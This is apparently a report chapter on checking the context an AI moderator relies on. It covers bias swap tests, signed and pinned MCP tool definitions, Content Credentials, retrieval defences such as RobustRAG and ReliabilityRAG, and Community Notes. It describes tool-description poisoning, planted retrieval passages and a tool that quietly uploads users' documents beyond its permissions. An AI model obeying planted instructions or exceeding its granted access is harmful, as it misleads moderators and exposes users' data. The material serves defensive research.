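### Measuring bias when no context is neutral

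Every search ranks some sources above others, and every archive omits some material. Schuster and colleagues write that no ranking of sources is perfect for all contexts. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised people may sometimes be more credible than the official account. Without a neutral context for comparison, calling any particular context biased may seem arbitrary.

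The objection is right about neutrality, but a platform can measure bias without a neutral starting point. It can keep the post fixed, change one feature of the context and see whether the verdict changes. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, published by idw, recommends a simple version: ask the same question with and without the source. A fuller swap test has four steps:

1. Save a set of posts together with the complete context for each.
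2. Run every case again with nothing changed, to see how much the verdicts vary on their own.
3. Change one feature, such as a source label or the order of two passages, and run the cases again.
4. Count the changes in each direction and compare them with the unchanged runs.

Suppose a platform tests 1,000 posts. When it reruns them unchanged, 20 verdicts switch from allow to remove and 20 switch from remove to allow, which is ordinary variation. When it reruns them with the author's stated nationality changed, 70 switch from allow to remove and 20 switch from remove to allow. This is a net shift of 50 posts, or five percentage points, towards removal.

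*SciTrue* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, shows how a swap test can expose a misleading result. The researchers showed Anthropic's Claude Opus two images and asked which one supported a claim. Its accuracy appeared to be 96.9%, but reversing the order of the images revealed a bias of about 15 points towards the first one. The researchers recommend asking in both orders and accepting an answer only if it is the same each time. A moderation system could send cases where the answers differ to a person.

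A test for biased context must change the context without changing the post. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested hate speech detection on 3,000 sentences by stating the speaker's ethnicity or by rewriting the sentence in a dialect. Stating the ethnicity leaves the sentence unchanged, but rewriting it changes the words, so a different verdict could come from either the perceived speaker or the new wording.

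Coverage gaps are harder to test because a platform can't add a fact-check that nobody has written. It can instead remove the fact-checks from claims that have plenty of coverage and measure how many verdicts change.

A swap test can show whether a change affects the verdict, but the platform has to decide whether it should, preferably before seeing the results. Replacing the water utility with an anonymous blog as the source of a test result should affect the verdict, but changing the nationality of the person who posted the warning should not.

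## Provenance: what a record of origin proves

A source label should affect a verdict when the source is the town's water utility, but anyone can type "water utility" at the top of a web page. A label is useful only if the platform can check it, and provenance records allow some of those checks.

A platform might want to know four things about the utility's notice in the water-supply example:

- who issued it, the utility or someone using its name
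- whether anyone has changed the text since then
- whose hands it passed through on the way, such as a search company or an archive
- whether it is true that the water was safe that morning

A good record can establish who issued the notice, whether anyone changed it and who handled it, but not whether the water was safe, because it covers only the history of the document.

### Hashes and signatures

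The same two techniques protect a notice, a photograph or a tool's description. The example here is the description of the platform's news search tool.

A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Finding a different description with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

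On its own, a hash shows only whether two texts are identical. If a provider publishes its description and the hash on the same website, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a secret that only the provider holds:

1. The provider generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. It writes the tool's definition, which includes the name, the description, the accepted inputs and a version number.
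3. Its software hashes the definition and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash.
4. The server sends the definition and the signature to the platform's host.
5. The host hashes the definition itself and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the description telling the model to treat warnings about this town as verified. The hash changes, so the old signature no longer matches. The attacker can compute the new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

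All of this depends on the host having the right public key, since an attacker who gets the host to accept their own key can sign anything. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) suggests shipping providers' keys with the host application, keeping them in a trusted registry, or using certificates like those browsers use to verify websites.

The host's software also has to check signatures, because a language model can't verify one by reading it. The words "signed and verified" on a page only add text to the model's context.

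### What a verified server name covers

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue, still in preview, that ties each server's name to a website or an account on GitHub, the code-hosting service. To publish under a name beginning with "com.example", a company must show that it controls example.com. Under the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, the company does this by putting a public key in the domain's settings or in a file on its website, then logging in with a signature from the matching private key. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, the publisher must now be an owner of the organisation, whereas ordinary membership used to be enough.

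These checks stop a stranger from publishing under the news company's name, but they don't cover the address where the server runs. Model Context Protocol's *remote servers* explains that a server named after example.com can point to a different domain, and that several publishers can list the same address. Before connecting, staff can compare the domain in the server's name with the one in its address.

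The registry does check software that a platform downloads and runs itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *package types*, a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) must include the same server name as its registry entry. This stops a publisher from claiming somebody else's image just by listing it.

The Model Context Protocol FAQ says that the registry entry for a published version can't be changed. However, the entry mainly records the server's name and where to find it. The host gets the tool descriptions from the server itself, so they can still change after the entry is published.

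A listing in the Model Context Protocol registry is not an endorsement either. The registry's *moderation policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the registry does not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. According to the Model Context Protocol overview of the registry, it leaves security scanning to the services that host the software and the marketplaces that reuse its listings.

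The name check can fail. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists a flaw in how separate copies of the registry software accepted GitHub logins. Someone who controlled one copy could gain permission to publish on another under a victim's GitHub name.

### Pinning and signing tool definitions

Pinning means saving an approved description and blocking anything that differs from it. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between a host and an MCP server and does this in four steps:

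1. When the host first connects to a server, the program blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the model.
2. A person reads the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions. The program makes certain hidden control characters visible, so they can't disguise text during the review.
3. If the person approves, the program saves the configuration and opens the connection.
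4. If a tool's description or inputs later change, or a new tool appears, the program blocks that tool until someone approves it. If the general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

Security engineers call this approach trust on first use. Its main practical advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the server's operator. A scanner that examines a server only at installation would miss a malicious update.

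Trail of Bits warns that reviewers who see frequent changes may start to miss malicious ones, and recommends that security engineers review changes centrally where servers change often. This suits a moderation platform, because one approved configuration serves every case. The platform also needs a plan for when a tool is blocked. Otherwise, a harmless rewording of the news search's description could leave the model without outside evidence until someone reviews the change.

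ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface that Bhatt and colleagues propose, adds signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The host rejects a tool if its signature is invalid, then compares the definition with the approved one. A new version needs fresh approval, and so does changed text under the same version number. If the server offers a version older than the approved one, the host follows its own policy.

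The table applies these measures to five problems with the news search tool. The entries follow from how each measure works. Trail of Bits designed its measures for general AI applications, as did Bhatt and colleagues, and neither group counted how many attacks its measures stop.

| Problem | Registry name check | Pinned description | Signed, versioned definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers a copy under a similar name | Shows a different owner, if staff look | No help at the first connection | Fails if the host expects the real provider's key |
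| An attacker takes over the server and edits the description | No help | Blocks the tool until staff approve it | Fails without the private key |
| The attacker has also stolen the private key | No help | Blocks the tool until staff approve it | Signature passes, but the change still needs approval |
| The provider's first description contains a planted instruction | No help | Preserves the instruction unless staff notice it | Preserves the instruction unless staff notice it |
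| The description stays the same, but the tool behaves differently | No help | No help | Usually no help |

Bhatt and colleagues say that signatures counter tool poisoning, by which they mean a fake tool that imitates a trusted one. They do not show that a signature stops a provider from planting an instruction in its own tool's description. A dishonest provider can still sign that description, and only a person or a filter that reads the text might catch the instruction.

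An example from Bhatt and colleagues shows why the last row is difficult. A wallpaper tool has permission to change a desktop background, and its provider later alters the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents and uploads some of them. They suggest adding a hash of the tool's programming interface to the signed definition. The hash would reveal a change in the tool's inputs or outputs, but the tool could start copying documents without changing either. Similarly, a news search could drop the local newspaper from its results while its signed definition stayed valid.

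### Checking the code behind a tool

A platform that runs the server on its own machines can also inspect the code. Docker, which makes software for packaging programs into containers, ties each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to a specific version of the source code. This doesn't help when the server runs on another company's machines, because the platform sees only the server's responses.

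Special processors may eventually narrow that gap. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that checks tool calls inside a protected area of a processor, where the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs. The processor signs a statement of which software and rules are running, and the gateway produces signed records of the calls. An outsider can then check which tools an AI system called, without having to trust the company that runs it.

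The protection currently ends at the gateway, so it doesn't cover the tool server's response. Siddique also acknowledges that researchers have extracted the signing keys from fully updated processors with equipment costing under $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine. Even with sound hardware, the signed statement shows which rules ran but not whether they were good.

A platform also can't easily tell whether a server shows it the same description as everyone else. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, proposes a public, signed log of tool definitions that allows additions but no deletions. A similar system already exists for website certificates. A host could compare the definition it received with the logged one, and researchers could examine definitions without an account on every server.

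Sohail tried 179 server addresses from two registries in June 2025 and reached 76. Of these, 63 (82.9%) required a login before showing their tools, so an outside scanner couldn't read the tool descriptions. The share of servers closed to scanners is uncertain, because this sample is small and old, and a larger survey that Shaikh and Montaruli cite found no authentication on 40.55% of 7,973 remote servers. A platform that moderates with a closed server can still read the descriptions through its own account.

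### Tool annotations and the case for trust labels

Servers can attach annotations to their tools. Four of these indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a server omits one of these, the host is meant to assume the riskier answer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) treats tool annotations as untrusted hints because servers write them about their own tools. A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog recounts this exchange and lists five open proposals for more annotations.

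The proposal most relevant to moderation is a draft from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, servers could attach these labels to results as well as tools, and each item in a mixed set, such as search results, could have its own label. The labels would stay with the data as it moved between tools.

The argument for such labels is that a host can't treat different kinds of text differently if they arrive in one block. With a label on each item, it could distinguish the utility's notice from a reader's comment below a newspaper article. It could also become stricter about later tool calls once text from the open web has entered the context. GitHub and OpenAI based their draft on gaps they found while running MCP in live systems.

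The argument against new labels is that a dishonest server can lie in them as easily as in the old ones. The blog post adds that a label does not make a model resist planted instructions, and that firm guarantees need technical controls such as network restrictions. It suggests asking what a client would do differently because of each proposal. Even the existing annotations have had limited use. When the post appeared, no MCP client let users filter tools by them.

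In moderation, a host can't safely trust a server's warnings, even if it ignores the server's reassurances. A corrupted search server could label the utility's genuine notice as malicious, and a host that then discarded the notice would lose its best evidence against the rumour. Believing only the warnings is reasonable when the worry is stolen data, since an attacker seems to gain nothing by calling its own results dangerous.

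New labels are therefore worth having for servers that the platform runs or has good reason to trust. For other servers, the platform's own software should write the labels from what it can observe, such as which server returned an item and which website the item came from.

### Who has to check

After finding no checks on tool descriptions in any framework, Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports.

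| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of MCP's software development kit | A server can change its tools after approval | Hosts protect against this by reviewing tool calls |
| LangChain, a framework | Tool data arrives without a check of its authenticity | The library passes on what it receives and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
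| LangChain | The library skips a check on the format of tool inputs | It works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | A server can alter a tool's formal definition | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

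Deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an accountability vacuum, in which each layer's maintainers hold the next layer responsible. But most of the replies assign responsibility to whoever builds and runs the application. The kit's maintainers name the host, while Microsoft and deepset assume that their users have chosen trustworthy servers. LangChain, in the replies quoted, says only that the check doesn't belong in its library. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification also requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. A platform that builds its own AI moderator is the host, so it has these responsibilities.

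The vendors are right that a general-purpose library can't know which servers a customer trusts, but it can detect a changed description without knowing that. Shaikh and Montaruli propose storing a hash of each description at the first connection and comparing it at later ones, which would take very little computing. Frameworks could reasonably do this by default and let the customer decide what to do next.

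The kit maintainers' answer is also too weak for moderation. A tool's description can change verdicts without any tool call, as in the translation-tool example, and a review of tool calls would miss this.

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, propose assigning the main defence to the earliest point where someone has both the authority and the information to prevent the attack, with a second defence behind it. They sorted attacks and existing defences this way and found that protection is concentrated on individual tools, with less for hosts, network connections and registries. They based these assignments on reasoned judgment and did not measure which arrangement stops the most attacks.

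Software package registries such as npm and PyPI grew quickly by being open, and Gaire and colleagues note that malicious packages eventually forced them to adopt stronger signing and publisher checks. If a platform waits for MCP's suppliers to agree, similar damage might occur first.

### Content Credentials for images and video

A platform's tools come from a few suppliers, and staff can review each one. But the evidence those tools return can come from anywhere, and the records of its origin vary with the type of material.

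For images, video and audio, the main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI image generator that supports the standard attaches a signed record to each file. The record describes how the file was made and includes a hash of its content. If someone alters the content with software that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that does support it adds a new signed entry that refers back to the original, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

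In the water-supply example, the newspaper's fact-check traced the rumour to an old photograph. If the camera had signed that photograph, its record might have shown that it was several years old. The moderator would then know it wasn't evidence of contamination today, though the water could still be contaminated. The record also covers only the file, so a user can post an authentic, signed photograph with any caption, and in this kind of rumour the caption is usually the false part.

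The record is often missing by the time anyone checks. Screenshots don't include it, and platforms can remove it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real.

One video is a small test, and a missing notice doesn't prove that the platform never read the credentials, since it could have used them internally without showing them to anyone. The result is discouraging for viewers, but a platform's own moderator is better placed, because the platform receives the file as the user uploads it and can check the credentials before its own software removes them. The platform can't recover credentials that a messaging app or another platform has already stripped, unless the creator also added a watermark or registered a fingerprint that leads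 back to the stored record.

### Records for web pages and fact-checks

A web page can change after a moderator has relied on it. Suppose the utility posts a report of clean samples at nine o'clock, then finds bacteria at noon and edits the same page. A verdict made at ten o'clock would then cite a page that contradicts it.

Some sites keep every version of a page. Wikipedia, for example, gives each revision of an article its own number and permanent address, so a moderation system can cite the exact text it used. For other sites, services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save dated copies. An archived copy is good evidence of what an address showed at a certain time, but it requires trust in the archive, which may not have saved the page at the relevant hour. A platform can also save its own copy, with the time and a hash, whenever it retrieves a page. This copy also helps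 anyone who later reviews the verdict.

With fact-checks, the main problem is impersonation. Many fact-checkers use ClaimReview, a shared format that lets software read the claim, the rating and the publisher's name. But anyone can add this markup to a page and enter a respected organisation's name. The platform should instead identify the publisher by the website's domain and check that domain against a list it maintains, perhaps starting with the members of the International Fact-Checking Network.

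That comparison is unreliable if the domain comes from a search server, which could misreport it. The platform can instead fetch the page itself over an encrypted connection, which confirms the domain and protects the text in transit. But the connection leaves no signature, so the platform can't later prove to an outsider what the site sent.

### When the record is sound and the claim isn't

The hardest case for provenance is a false statement from a genuine source. Suppose the utility knows that the water is contaminated and publishes a signed notice calling it safe. The signature is valid, the text is unchanged and the platform fetched it directly. A resident posts accurate test results without a signature. A moderator that treats a valid signature as a sign of truth would remove the resident's warning.

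The signature can't help the residents who drank the water that morning, but it does make it hard for the utility to deny later that it issued the notice. If the contamination is discovered, the platform has firm evidence of who misled it and can review other verdicts that relied on the utility.

An honest utility might instead lose control of its website. If it keeps its signing key on a separate machine, an attacker who steals the website's password can publish a false notice but can't sign it. The missing signature is a warning only if the platform knows this utility signs every notice. If the attacker also steals the key, false notices pass every check until the utility discovers the theft and revokes the key. An independent timestamp on each notice would then help the platform tell which ones were issued before the theft.

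Repetition causes a different problem. Ten websites might report that a laboratory found bacteria, each having copied the story from another. Each site could truthfully sign its own article, giving the platform ten valid records of who published the story but none of where it began. Finding the origin can settle whether a story is true, as it did with Sean Connery's supposed letter to Apple. Signed articles can lead back to the origin only if each publisher links to the source it used. If the links stop before the origin, the platform has no grounds for counting the ten articles as independent reports.

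### Honest material with no record

A resident who films brown water coming from a kitchen tap may have a phone that doesn't support Content Credentials, or may send the video through an app that removes them. Either way, the platform receives a true video with no provenance record.

How much the missing record should count against the video depends on how common such records are. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 videos about local emergencies, 800 honest and 200 misleading. The shares in the table are invented to show the effect.

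| | Credentials are rare | Credentials are common |
|---|---|---|
| Honest videos with credentials | 5% | 90% |
| Misleading videos with credentials | 1% | 10% |
| Honest videos without credentials | 760 | 80 |
| Misleading videos without credentials | 198 | 180 |
| Chance that a video without credentials is misleading | 20.7% | 69.2% |

When credentials are rare, a video without them is only slightly more likely to be misleading than the average video (20.7% rather than 20%). Their absence becomes a real warning sign once they are common, but even then, a rule that removed every video without credentials would remove 80 honest ones, which would tend to come from people with old phones, cheap software or a reason to hide their identity.

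The main objection to requiring provenance is that it penalises witnesses and small publishers. A large news company can afford signing software and staff to protect its keys, while a volunteer who runs a town's news page may have neither. A witness to police violence may have good reason to avoid any record that could be traced to them. Whoever decides which signers to trust also gains power over everyone else. Siddique, who favours signed evidence, concedes that a commercial vouching authority would bring back some of the concentration that open formats are meant to avoid.

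Some of these burdens can be reduced. Content Credentials can identify the camera or editing program without naming the person who used it, and publishing in the MCP Registry requires only a GitHub account. But better tools won't help someone whose video has already lost its record or who can't risk creating one.

The objection is convincing for posts and eyewitness evidence, but much less so for tools. An MCP server's operator is a supplier whose text may enter the context of every case, and the platform can make signed tool definitions a condition of the contract. The platform can also require signatures on notices from a utility that has promised to sign them. Valid credentials should count in favour of a resident's video of brown tap water, but if they are missing, the platform should look for other evidence.

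## Validation: checking context before relying on it

Provenance covers only an item's history, so a platform needs other checks before relying on the item. Checks of form, source and substance (whether other evidence supports the item) catch different failures and require different amounts of effort.

| Check | Example for the water-supply post | Failures it catches | Failures it misses | Cost |
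|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The notice has today's date and a status of "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" | Old notices, missing fields, free text where a fixed value belongs | False values in the right format | Almost no delay; loses sources that publish in an unusual format |
| Source | The notice comes from a website on the platform's list | Impostors and anonymous pages | Mistakes and lies by listed sources | Little delay; loses witnesses and small publishers |
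| Substance | The health authority's own samples agree with the notice | Claims that other evidence contradicts | Errors that all the sources share | Seconds to hours; loses claims that only one source has reported |

### Form and source

A schema formally defines the fields an item must have and the values each field may take. Software can use it to reject a test result that has no date or no valid status. A field that accepts only "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" can't contain a planted instruction, but a platform can't restrict the text of a news article this way.

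Dates need particular care, because context that passed a check yesterday may not be reliable today, and the date on a page is only the publisher's claim.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes on X, describe both simple and demanding checks in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). AI programs can now propose notes too, but to qualify, a program must show that the links work in at least 95% of its 50 most recent notes. A working link shows that a page exists, but not that it supports the note.

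The largest of these programs, the Community Writer, therefore also checks whether the cited pages support its note when a post contains images or video. It compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of those pages. If the note says a photograph is old, a cited page must show exactly the same photograph. For the water rumour, a general article about misused pictures would fail this check.

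The usual way to check a source is against an allowlist, which names the sources a system may use. For MCP servers, Palo Alto Networks recommends a formal approval process and an inventory of approved servers. But approving a search server doesn't approve the websites in its results, so a platform needs a separate list for those. A list limited to government agencies and national news organisations would exclude an anonymous page about bacteria, but also the local newspaper that traced the photograph.

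A reputation rating gives each source a score, so the system can give a little-known site less weight without ignoring it.

### When five sources count as one

Corroboration is useful because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Take five sources that each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the water is safe, and are each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong:

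| Sources that are wrong | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² | 0.810% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 | 0.045% |
| All five | 0.1⁵ | 0.001% |
| Three or more | Sum of the above | 0.856% |

If all five copy one source, they are all wrong whenever it is, so the figure returns to 10%. It doesn't take five copies to get there:

| Sources repeating the same original | Chance of a wrong majority |
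|---|---|
| None | 0.86% |
| Two | 2.8% |
| Three, four or five | 10% |

Three copies form a majority, so the other two sources can't correct them. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a group of independent, competent judges becomes more accurate as it grows. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) notes that the theorem's assumptions, including independence, rarely hold in practice. The 10% is also a rate of honest error, whereas someone who plants passages makes them all wrong on purpose.

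For the water-supply post, the search might return the utility's notice, three news reports that quote it, and a statement from the health authority, which took its own samples. Those five pages come from two original sources. Going by the majority of pages is no more reliable than relying on the utility alone, because four of the five give the utility's result.

The platform could instead count each origin once and act only when the two agree. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they agree in 82% of cases and are wrong in 1.2% of those. They disagree in the other 18%, so the platform gains accuracy but can decide fewer cases without a third source or a person.

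Software can detect copied text and follow links back to an original, but it will often miss a rewritten story. It is better to ask how each source got its information. A laboratory that tested a sample and a reporter who read the laboratory's press release don't provide separate evidence.

#### Breaking news

In the first hour of a real emergency, there may be only one source. For example, a resident may repeat a warning that the utility has just issued, before the health authority or any newspaper has published anything. A platform that requires two sources to leave a warning up will remove this true one, but if it instead requires two sources to take a warning down, a false one can spread until the second source appears.

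Counting sources can't settle whether a new claim is true, so the platform has to decide whether leaving up a false claim or removing a true one would do more harm. For a warning about drinking water, leaving the post up with an "unconfirmed" label seems better than removing it, because people can use bottled water for a few hours if the warning turns out to be false. The system should also repeat the search at short intervals. A missing second source in the first hour means only that the claim is new, but if the water utility has still said nothing a day later, that would be evidence against it.

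### RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

Counting how many sources agree requires a clear answer from each one. If a model reads all the passages together instead, one planted passage can influence how it interprets the others.

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, presented as the first defence with a provable guarantee against this, keeps the passages apart:

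1. The system retrieves a fixed number of passages, usually ten.
2. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. Software combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. Suppose an attacker can insert one passage, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. Of the nine genuine passages left, six lead to "safe", two to "unsafe" and one to no answer. The attacker can add only one vote, so "safe" wins whatever the planted passage contains. If the count were four to three, the attacker could force a tie, and "safe" would no longer be guaranteed to win. For a guarantee, the leading answer must be ahead by more votes than there are planted passages.

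Longer answers are harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another combines the model's predictions for each next word.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With the defence, Llama 2 was guaranteed to answer 69% of multiple-choice questions about the news correctly, even if an attacker had planted any one of the ten passages. An attack on the other 31% might or might not succeed. When there was no attack, the model's accuracy was 78% with the defence and 79% without it.

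Performance dropped more on other tasks. One version lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on short-answer news questions from 69% to 62%, although the keyword version scored 71%. On biographies, the keyword version lowered Llama 2's quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100. Answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long. These models are long out of date and each question set had only 100 questions, so the reasoning behind the guarantee matters more now than the percentages.

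The voting version suits moderation well because a platform already has a fixed list of verdicts. But a verdict often depends on combining facts, such as a photograph's age and this morning's test results, which a model can't do if it reads one passage at a time. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such problems into simpler questions and applying the defence to each.

The guarantee also depends on the attacker controlling few of the retrieved passages, and it disappears when five of ten are planted. This assumption is common. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents a newer method of combining passages, uses a default test with one poisoned text among eight. In the Fact2Fiction attack, however, planted passages made up most of what one fact-checker retrieved, and voting among passages can't protect a system in that situation.

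### ReliabilityRAG: finding the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each passage, but uses those answers to decide which passages to keep. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The software finds the largest group of passages with no contradictions, and if two groups are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked search results. The main model then reads the chosen passages together, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords.

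Shen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved passages. In the attacks shown here, the top-ranked passage contained a planted instruction. The first two result columns show accuracy in per cent, and the third a quality score out of 100.

| Method | News questions: no attack / attack | General questions: no attack / attack | Biographies: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 / 49 | 66.6 / 31.2 | 81.0 / 65.6 |
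| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 / 68 | 60.4 / 57.6 | 61.2 / 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 | 66.0 / 59.6 | 80.1 / 77.9 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point, while RobustRAG lost about 6 points on the questions and 20 on the biographies. With a different model, Mistral-7B, and ten passages, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. A user would hardly notice the delay, but a platform that checks millions of posts would have to pay for the extra computing.

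The mathematical guarantee has stricter conditions. The attacker must control no more than a fifth of the passages, and the contradiction checker must make few mistakes. Then the chance that the chosen group contains a malicious passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half of the passages are malicious.

Real checkers make mistakes, and the most important are false alarms, in which the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers. The theorem requires the false alarm rate to be below 1 divided by twice the number of honest passages. That limit is 6.25% with eight honest passages and 1.25% with 40. The checker in the experiments was about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70.2% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures also count other kinds of error, so they don't show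 whether the condition holds. The experimental results are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Shen and colleagues also tested planted text that hedged between the true and false answers to avoid an obvious contradiction. This text got into the chosen group more often when it was the top result, but overall accuracy did not fall, because the model usually picked the correct answer from the genuine passages.

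A consistent majority can also be out of date. If the utility finds bacteria at noon, its new notice contradicts every report from that morning, and the method could discard the only correct passage. A moderation system should therefore check dates first and compare only reports about the same period. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues tested moderation, so their accuracy figures are not direct evidence of how well their methods would work there.

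### Whose judgment goes into a source rating

ReliabilityRAG uses a search engine's ranking to break ties, so it depends on outside judgment, just as an allowlist depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it. Critics object that source ratings reflect the politics of the people who make them. A rater who trusts official institutions may give low scores to outlets that challenge them, and an AI moderator would then apply that preference to millions of posts while appearing neutral. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that labelling notes as true or false similarly tends to draw criticism from one or both political camps.

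Supporters can reply that ratings can be based on an outlet's conduct, such as whether it corrects mistakes and names its owners, rather than on its opinions. This helps, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and a rule that rewards a formal corrections policy favours organisations with the staff to run one.

A platform that doesn't rate sources explicitly still rates them implicitly. Search engines rank their results, and Schuster and colleagues found that models generally favour government sources over social media accounts. A published list of source ratings at least lets outsiders see these preferences and challenge them. Swapping in lists from people with different politics can also show how much the choice of list matters.

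The criticism of source ratings is convincing against a single score for everything an outlet publishes, but less so against narrow ratings. A platform can accept a water utility as a source for the day's test results without trusting its account of who caused a leak. Community Notes instead asks people who usually disagree to rate each note rather than its source.

### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

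On Community Notes, contributors write short notes about posts, usually with links to sources, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's own generosity compared with that average.
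- iₙ, the note intercept, is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale, which the model works out from rating patterns. In practice, it usually matches the political left and right.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear publicly. The note must also pass several other checks.

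As an invented example, let μ be 0.2, and let all raters be of average generosity, half with a viewpoint of −0.5 and half with +0.5. If everyone rates a note helpful, the model gives it an intercept of 0.8 and a viewpoint factor of 0, so it passes. If the +0.5 group rates it helpful and the other group doesn't, the intercept is 0.3 and the viewpoint factor is 1, so it fails. Another hundred helpful ratings from the +0.5 group wouldn't change this, because the viewpoint term already explains them.

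#### Why publication is slow

That calculation leaves out a penalty for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works roughly like adding nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With five ratings, the unanimously helpful note would have an intercept of only 0.29, and it would need nine ratings to reach 0.40. A note with weaker support, averaging 0.5 after the same adjustments, would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

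The penalty guards against publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had failed only the intercept test. About a third would have passed if more ratings of the same quality had arrived. Many never get more ratings because people soon lose interest.

X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites research showing that only 13.5% of helpful notes are attached by the time about half of a post's activity is over. More notes won't solve this without more raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

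Researchers have proposed rules for publishing notes faster. Goyal and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose past ratings track note quality well. Their method reached the same accuracy on popular notes with 26–40% fewer ratings. Laprevotte would publish a note once its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did, a modest gain in an emergency.

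#### Accuracy and manipulation

The evidence that published notes are accurate is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. They also cite research showing that notes on common false claims tend to build on professional fact-checks, so an AI moderator that finds both a note and the fact-check behind it should count them as one source.

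The rating system can fail even when all raters are honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated raters and notes. With realistic numbers of ratings, it consistently left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. When 5–20% of raters deliberately marked down certain helpful notes, they could block them from publication.

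Coordinated accounts could also get poor notes published by building up rating histories that make them look like people with opposing views. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Gaming Consensus* with real data from X. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have passed the intercept threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

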